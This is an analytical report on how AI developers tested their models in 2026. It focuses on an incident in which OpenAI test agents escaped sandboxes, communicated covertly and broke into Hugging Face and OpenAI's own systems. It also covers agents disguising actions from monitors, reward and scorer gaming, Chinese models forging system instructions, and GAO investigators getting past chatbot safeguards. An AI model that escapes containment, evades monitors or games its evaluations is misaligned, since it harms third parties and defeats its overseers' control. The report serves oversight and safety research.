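Publications are an even weaker measure. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, which is the most important work to compare with safety research.

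Company accounts do not show how much developers put into these teams either. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers into categories such as computing for research, other computing and staff, with no separate category for safety. A regulator who wanted to know whether a company had enough testers would have to ask the company directly and specify who counts as a tester.

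### Competition and the time left for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, down from several months previously. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts can be true, because a computer can run a thousand short tasks overnight, but experts still need time to look for unfamiliar kinds of failure.

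The pressure has since grown. In November 2026, an independent monitoring group estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). AI agents do much of the additional work. By August, they were working 19 hours for every hour a person worked in Anthropic's research departments. Code changes per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. Testers can also use agents, but agents can't replace their few specialists. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and add safeguards.

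Some of the pressure comes from inside the companies. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years when the company cut back his team, told the Senate committee that AI companies put deployment ahead of rigorous testing and so might miss dangerous capabilities. Margaret Mitchell, a former researcher at Google and Microsoft, said that promotions and raises push employees to release products without enough thought about their effects. Staff can therefore feel pressure to hurry even if no executive tells them to.

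In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, the clearest sign that competition can weaken a commitment. The narrower promise that replaced it depends largely on how close competitors are, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge.

A simple example shows the force of Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. If one pauses, the combined risk falls from about 1% to 0.5%, but that company may lose most of its customers. The remaining risk could even rise if those customers move to the less careful company. Each company can reasonably decide to go ahead, although both would prefer that neither did.

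That is a good argument for an agreement between developers, or for a law that binds them all. It is less convincing as a reason for a company to abandon its own limit, because every competitor can use the same argument, and a promise to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep. Anthropic took the same position when it went public. According to Mowshowitz, the company will accept embedded evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research.

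The rewritten policy makes some trade-offs easier to see. Anthropic keeps a public record of changes to its safety roadmap. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" safety research from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into another safety goal that it thought would do more good. At the end of June, the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. It evidently had enough money to pursue both goals at once, so it was probably short of skilled people or their time.

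## What internal testing has caught and what it has missed

To learn whether internal testing works, we have to look at particular decisions and failures, and there were plenty of both in 2026. Headcounts and budgets only measure how much effort goes into testing.

A *catch* is a test finding that changed a company's decision, for example by leading it to delay a release or add a safeguard. A *miss* is a danger that a company failed to find, or found and did not act on, before it caused harm or an outsider discovered it. A *testing accident* is harm caused by the test itself, such as when a model escapes the computer where staff are testing its hacking skills. An event can be both a miss and an accident.

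### A lopsided record

Companies announce the dangers their own testing catches, but the ones it misses often come out through victims, government testers or prosecutors. Suppose a testing team faces 20 dangers and catches 10. If the company announces eight of those catches and outsiders notice two of the misses, the team appears to have caught 80% of the dangers when it caught 50%.

The public record can also be biased the other way, toward misses. A company may keep quiet about a problem its testers caught because the details would help attackers, and routine fixes aren't newsworthy, while a break-in can get months of coverage. We therefore can't use the known cases to estimate what share of problems testing catches, but they do show how particular failures happened.

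The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, became known when the company disclosed on 16 July 2026 that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken in. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own models were probably responsible. Its investigation had begun with an alert on 19 July, triggered because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. If they hadn't, OpenAI might have taken much longer to link the break-in to its models.

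### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

The clearest catch of 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out hacking abilities at the Critical level, based on several days of internal evaluations and the opinions of experts. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

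In response to the finding, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It also encrypted saved copies of the model, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. Only a small group of testers would get the advanced hacking functions at first, with access later expanding through a programme for defensive security work. OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company is unlikely to inconvenience paying customers just for appearances, so this is fairly good evidence that the rating influenced its decisions.

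The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* gives two results from OpenAI's tests of the safeguards and of Astra's behaviour:

- In attempts to get round the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- When it faced difficult tasks, Astra stayed within them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach decoy systems that were off limits in 56% of comparable tests without production safeguards.

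The refusal rate is a large improvement, but it is not enough protection by itself. If each prohibited request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 of them would get at least one through about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore depends on monitoring to identify such a person. The decoy result is encouraging but less conclusive, since a model that detects a decoy may avoid it and still enter a real system.

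OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and described it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The Critical rating led to a release with limits, which the company's framework allows if the safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI was again the one to judge whether they were.

The timing also makes the catch less impressive. By 7 August, OpenAI had known for more than two weeks that its models had broken into another company. On 19 July, a different internal model from Astra's family had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. The result should not have surprised anyone at OpenAI, although the evaluations measured Astra's abilities much more carefully than an accident could.

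OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations after releasing Astra and added the model's results on the new versions, according to a 22 September note in the system card (OpenAI, 2026). Replacing old tests is good practice, but the decision to release relied partly on tests that OpenAI revised within three weeks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays inside

In September OpenAI also decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent had gone beyond the scope of its tasks, ITPro reported. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

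This is a stronger catch than the previous one. OpenAI withheld the model from all customers because of how it behaved in internal tests. With GPT-6 Astra, the main worry was what a malicious user could do, which a company can address by restricting access. Restricting access helps less when a model exceeds its instructions, because any user might trigger that behavior with an ordinary request.

The case also shows the risk of judging a new model by its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra had stayed in scope in OpenAI's decoy tests, so a tester might have wrongly assumed that a closely related model would too. Further training can make a model's behaviour better or worse, so testers need to rerun all the behavioural tests.

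But withholding a model from release protects only people outside the company, and only if the model stays inside. The models that attacked Hugging Face were not being prepared for release to customers.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but they could download software through an internal OpenAI service that many of them shared.

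Of the two models in the attack, the unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in groups, and never intended to release it.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in these experiments found a way to communicate through the shared service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

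OpenAI's report shows that the signs had been there for weeks.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other messages, then got onto the internet without permission | An internal team noticed examples of both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during a hacking test | Responders traced an alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
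| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, which went down | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | | Staff rebuilt the service, reported a flaw to its maker and restarted hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | Responders followed an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

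At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of these were credentials for the intrusion detection tool, so the test had begun to threaten the system meant to catch such failures. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

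Impossible tasks were one cause. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever answered correctly, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the message board.

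OpenAI was right to keep the unsolved tasks, because a new ability would first appear on a task that no model has solved. But an expert should confirm that each task has a solution. The ExploitGym paper had already warned that some might not.

OpenAI's training had also encouraged the behaviour. When staff reviewed old training runs, they found agents that had got round the limits of a task and been rewarded for completing it. This kind of probing became more common over at least one of the runs that produced the research model. The model had therefore already learned, before testers tried to contain it, that looking for ways out could earn a reward.

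The testers had also removed more protection than the test needed. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The testers could have kept such a reviewer and set it to allow attacks on the practice target but stop all others. These results are preliminary and come from a company explaining its own accident, but the distinction between attacks on the practice target and attacks on anything else is sound.

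### What METR could check

OpenAI and METR describe the agents' aim differently. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. By then the agents had a way of producing the answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them. If the agents were looking for solutions, hiding the answers better could help prevent similar attacks, but it would not address the motive METR describes.

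METR also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements can be true, because an intact log can still contain a command that did something other than what it appeared to do. Testers therefore can't always establish what happened by reading a model's transcript.

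The investigation was valuable but narrow. Three researchers, one of them from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had over a thousand transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

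METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, its planned repairs, or the earlier incidents in training. Almost everything the public knows about who saw the warnings and what they did next comes from OpenAI alone. The account is more believable because it embarrasses the company, but it leaves out the names of the teams involved and the reasons for the advice of 27 June.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the new system reads the models' written reasoning, where agents were quite open about what they were doing. But staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. The more important change may therefore be the new rule that a team must pause a test if it cannot explain a serious alert within 30 minutes.

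### Accidents at other developers

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports. Anthropic said on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

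A misconfigured test differs from an escape like the one at OpenAI, where agents broke through barriers by exploiting a flaw that nobody had known about. In a misconfigured test, the barrier is missing or has a gap that people left by mistake, so a model can end up attacking a real company without being unusually good at escaping. People can learn less about the model from such an accident, and more about the testers. It is also much easier to prevent, because someone can check beforehand that the practice network has no route to the internet.

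ITPro names an outside testing firm, Irregular, as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If several developers buy tests from the same supplier, one mistake can affect all of them. The resulting incidents are then not independent evidence that each company is careless, and developers should take little reassurance from competitors using the same tests.

The known cases are probably a small part of the total. METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to systematically record such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. These records would make the evidence less lopsided by including failures that had no victim to report them.

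Harder tests may also cause more accidents. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was preparing a more difficult hacking test built on unpublished flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that one frontier developer told him its model could simply search for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money by letting the model practice on strangers' computers.

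### Four chatbots and a covert test

Accidents show how companies handle their tests. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested the companies' products to see how well they withstand misuse.

In spring 2026, GAO's investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electricity grid. Safeguards, including refusals, activated in all four, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO published the results on 18 November without revealing its prompts or which chatbot produced which plan.

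GAO called the plans largely viable. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that outside experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. But one plan gave the wrong date for an event, and others had inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

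Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance and no basis for comparing the chatbots, and GAO agreed. But we learn more about a safeguard from a few successful attempts to get past it than from a few failed ones. If every trial had the same chance of success, four successes in four trials would put that chance at 47% or higher, with 95% confidence. The test can't show whether the safeguards fail half the time or every time, but neither rate would be acceptable for safeguards meant to stop a bomb plot.

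The companies had a better objection about uplift. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO replied that measuring this was outside its scope. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, who had used outside sources and their own experience. GAO therefore showed that people can get past the safeguards, but not how much more dangerous this makes them.

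The tests also used older models. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had made considerable improvements since then and tests its safeguards internally and with outside experts, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI had also given GPT-6 Astra the requests that produced 325 of the responses, and the model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. The test is also easy to pass because it reuses old prompts, and a real attacker would write new ones once those stopped working.

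Monitoring did little to make up for the weak refusals. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the conversations, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

It is less clear that the companies' testers missed anything. They may have told their managers that a patient user could get past the safeguards, and the managers may have accepted that risk in a product for millions of harmless people. If so, the testing worked, and the dispute is about the managers' decision. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could "reproduce the results". The request is weak evidence that the company could not yet connect GAO's success to a weakness it already knew, since it might have asked out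 of ordinary diligence.

The weakness that the UK's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5's safeguards is a clearer miss, since OpenAI would presumably have tried to fix it earlier if its own testers had found it. Other outside testers often work under worse conditions. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks before a release and have to share a single, rate-limited connection to the model. When they find nothing, it may be because they ran out of time.

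### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that they created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has tested the allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). The state is seeking financial penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

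California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

The count of 80 incidents is still hard to interpret. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved 700 agents, counts as one incident, and another might involve a single agent visiting a forbidden website. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. We would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, since 80 failures in a hundred tests would be a much higher rate than 80 in a million.

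Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth". His office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, told the affected organisations, and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general's office. The other developers' accidents support his complaint about being singled out, but they don't show that OpenAI's own precautions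 were good enough.

The attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to a statement from Bonta's office in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" with a rare combination of causes. The state's account seems closer to the truth. OpenAI could not have known about the flaw that the agents used after 7 July, because nobody had discovered it yet. But its staff had just found that agents had taken administrator control of the same service, so they had good reason to expect the agents to look for another way through.

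The claim about culture is harder to establish, because a company that put growth first might have restarted its tests after two days, but so might a careful company whose engineers believed they had fixed the fault. The decisive evidence would be a record showing that someone asked to wait and was overruled because of a deadline.

### Whether the testers could see, and whether they could act

In some of the failures of 2026, developers did not see what their models were doing. Anthropic's usual monitoring was off when its models broke into three organisations. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came 11 days later. OpenAI needed the kind of automatic monitoring that it already used on its employees' coding agents. A larger team of experts would not have solved the problem, because people cannot read the output of tens of thousands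 of agents.

But in the weeks before, OpenAI had information that did not reach the people who could use it. People inside the company knew about the messages and the internet access in May, the misuse of the shared service in June, and the agents' takeover of that service in July. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although the responders to the June alert had identified it.

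The response in early July is perhaps the most instructive, because the staff did act, and quickly. They treated the problem as a software fault, closed the holes they had found and told the manufacturer, as a good computer security team would after a break-in. A safety tester would have asked why the models had attacked the service and what they would try once it was back. Patching the service could not answer those questions, and the agents were online again a day after the tests resumed.

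Also, the research model was not going to be released, so no launch decision depended on its safety, and possibly nobody had to judge whether it was safe. OpenAI now plans to run alignment evaluations on models it uses only internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests and that release is no longer the important barrier, which is difficult to dispute after what happened in July.

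The Astra models had all the conditions for internal testing to catch a problem: a release date, a written standard or a clear test of behaviour, and executives who had to decide. The work that led to the Hugging Face attack lacked these conditions, and the main cause of the attack was a failure to act on what some employees had already seen. A bigger testing budget would do less to fix that than giving someone the authority to stop a test and a duty to pass on what they know.

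OpenAI's report does not identify which teams saw the early signs, so it would be unfair to blame the testers. California's lawsuit could reveal which teams they were if it forces the company to hand over its internal records from 27 June, when somebody looked at the evidence and advised letting the test run.

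## How testing differs between American, European and Chinese developers

Most of the publicly known testing failures of 2026 happened at American companies. Chinese developers have announced no comparable break-in. Their models may be better contained, their staff may run fewer dangerous tests, or they may keep the results private. These possibilities are hard to distinguish with the available evidence.

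### Ability, practice and publication

A company with the people and tools to test its models may still skip tests before a rushed launch, and one that runs every test may keep the results private. Outsiders mostly see what a company publishes, so a low rating may mean poor testing or only poor disclosure.

CyberGym is a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic and Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu AI, have both run it but presented the results differently. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.7's score as part of its assessment of hacking risk. Z.ai reported a score of 43.2% for its GLM-5 model in a technical paper, but not as part of a risk assessment, and there is no sign that anyone used the score to decide whether the model was safe to release.

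### The Summer 2026 safety index

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

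Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Oxford AI governance researcher Robert Trager, and Yi Zeng, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert graded only some of the domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

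Risk assessment is the domain closest to the work of an internal testing team. The experts considered six things:

- whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities
- how clearly it describes its elicitation
- whether it runs uplift trials with people
- whether outsiders review its internal tests
- whether outsiders test the model before release
- whether it pays people who find ways to make the model misbehave

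The staff looked at one flagship model from each company, such as GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4. The table's last column shows which of five dangers each company had published tests for: biology and chemistry, hacking, automated AI research, misalignment, and manipulation of people.

| Company | Base | Overall score | Risk assessment | Published tests of the flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | All five dangers |
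| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | All but manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | London, with an American parent | 2.01 | C+ | All five |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | All but manipulation |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | None as risk assessment |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | None |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D− | All but AI research, in little detail |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | None |
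| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | None |

The institute counts the overall scores of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as failing grades, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

A developer's country is only a weak predictor of its overall score. The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, but the gap between Anthropic's and xAI's scores is about twice the gap between those averages, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

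A company's country matters more for whether it has published tests of dangerous abilities. All five American-owned companies, including xAI, had published some, while the other four had published none. xAI's low overall score comes partly from other domains, such as governance and the harm its products have already done.

Even the leaders earned only a C, which on the panel's scale means partial assessments, uneven elicitation and little outside input. No company had run an uplift trial on its flagship model or commissioned an independent review of its internal tests. Anthropic had run two uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7, so the experts would probably have seen a stronger set of tests if the institute had chosen the earlier model.

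Companies also differed in how many outside testers they named. Meta named eight organisations that had worked on the safety of its Muse Spark model. OpenAI named at least five for GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind named three for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic named only the UK's AI Security Institute in its system card for Opus 4.7. Z.ai said it had commissioned no external testing before release. Meta had the most testers but got a D+, so the number of testers is a poor guide to quality.

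Timing may matter more, because a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's staff were using the model widely. Meta's outside testers finished before Meta's staff were widely using the model they tested.

### How far to trust the grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect its own concerns. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are two of ten indicators in one of six domains. If the experts weighted all indicators and domains equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score, which is too little to explain the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's scores.

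The panel's views could have a larger effect. David Krueger, one of its seven members, calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the index. An expert who thinks the whole industry is reckless will probably give every company a lower grade, so the companies' ranking is more reliable than their letter grades.

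A more serious limitation is that the index rewards publication. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Even a company near the top of the index can leave things out of its reports. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model.

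OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment, but the evidence for that ranking ended less than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The experts could not have foreseen the break-in, but none of the six indicators covers whether a company can contain the models it is testing.

Good published tests do not guarantee strong safeguards. The Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards on the three top scorers' chatbots and on xAI's Grok.

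### xAI and Mistral

Among the American companies, xAI has published the least about its safety testing. For Grok 4.1, it reported scores on questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, and on tests of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It published nothing on the model's ability to do AI research.

The tests found that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, yet xAI assigned it no risk level. According to the panel, xAI has no procedure that connects a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. A tester at xAI who found a dangerous result would therefore not know what had to happen next. The company also pays outsiders who report security flaws, but it explicitly excludes model behaviour, such as ways round Grok's safeguards.

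Based on public evidence, the institute writes that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. xAI did not answer the survey for this edition, though it had for every previous one, and it may employ testers whose work outsiders never see. Still, a company with a substantial team could easily correct the impression.

Mistral published even less. The institute found no dangerous-capability tests, external testing or bug bounty for Mistral Large 3. It also found no safety framework, although the company has signed the Seoul commitments. The panel believes Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

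Mistral's last place is weak evidence about European developers in general. It is the only one in the index, the previous edition did not grade it, and the institute deliberately includes at least one company from each of the three continents that lead in AI. If Google DeepMind counted as European because of its London headquarters, Europe would have both the third-best company and the worst.

Mistral's score is also weak evidence about European law. The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell their models in Europe, wherever they are based, so it can't easily explain why Mistral publishes less than Anthropic. Some compliance deadlines also hadn't yet passed when the institute collected its evidence. Mistral's case does show that a developer based in the region with the most ambitious AI law can still publish almost nothing about dangerous capabilities.

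### A count of 857 Chinese releases

In October 2026, the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by Chinese developers. According to The Indian Express, its researchers reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai.

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
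|---|---|---|
| Result published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but apparently no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

To count, a company had to publish a specific result for a named model. The result could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that staff had tested the model or trained it to be safe was not enough. The standard is generous in that a toxicity score counted as much as a full set of biology tests.

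The low percentages are hard to interpret. The nine companies released about 95 models each, so many of those models must have been smaller or specialised versions. A developer that released a flagship model and 19 smaller versions of it would score only 5% if it published a thorough safety report on the flagship alone, even though that was its most dangerous model. The count also goes back to 2021, before public reports on dangerous capabilities were common anywhere.

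SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers, so China's 3.6% should not be compared with an assumed American rate of nearly 100%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for major launches, but they also release minor models, which nobody has counted in the same way.

A second finding, which avoids this problem, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish tests in these areas for their flagship models. The finding is consistent with the F grades that the three Chinese companies received for risk assessment, but the agreement adds only limited support because both studies looked mainly at public documents and would miss any test that a company kept private.

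### What Chinese developers reveal about their own tests

Chinese companies certainly run private tests, because they describe some of their problems in technical papers. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched their 2026 papers for signs of the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

DeepSeek disclosed the most. It reported that its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Xiaomi and Z.ai also reported agents that used the network access in their sandboxes to look for answers elsewhere. Moonshot wrote that early versions of its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems during training, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". MiniMax discussed how its models game their rewards but did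 not say whether they had tried to leave a sandbox.

Someone at DeepSeek must have been watching closely to record a forged instruction. But such accounts of trouble during training and testing seldom include the details a system card would, such as how often the behaviour occurred and what the company decided to do about it. They show that staff noticed a problem, but not that anyone was assigned to look for it.

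Alibaba offers better evidence that it is able to do this kind of testing. In a paper in late September, the business group that houses its AI units compared its latest model, Qwen3.8, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to look for answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers did not measure how many attempts succeeded, but they did test for misbehaviour across developers and report an unflattering result about Alibaba's own model. Alibaba could therefore test its models routinely before release and publish the results.

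Outside testers have found similar behaviour. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That month an American start-up, Frontier Security, tested the same model in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to some websites, and the model immediately accessed GitHub.

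Z.ai was the only Chinese developer to describe its safety staff in the institute's survey. Its "Safety Center" has more than 10 technical employees, who work on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and other protections for its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named more teams but gave no staff numbers. Z.ai's description fits a group that builds safeguards better than one that looks for dangerous abilities. Z.ai did not say how much time the group spends attacking those safeguards, which would determine whether it counts as an internal safety testing team.

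Z.ai also told the institute that it had held a live emergency drill in the past year and keeps a 24-hour duty roster. It has a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk, while OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. But Z.ai has not published a safety framework, so the public can't tell what that limit is or which tests would reveal a breach.

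### The pledge of December 2024

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compares them with the Seoul commitments of seven months earlier. He thinks one probably inspired the other because they are so similar, with identical language in places.

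Signatories of both documents promised to use red-teaming to identify severe threats, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to build organisational structures that promote the security of frontier systems. Only the last promise bears on testing teams, though a company could keep it without having a dedicated team.

The Chinese document also covers a broader range of safety issues. It asks companies to prioritize testing whether models are safe and reliable in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A separate commitment asks them to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI in frontier fields. A company could therefore test extensively in line with the pledge without checking whether its model would help anyone make a pathogen.

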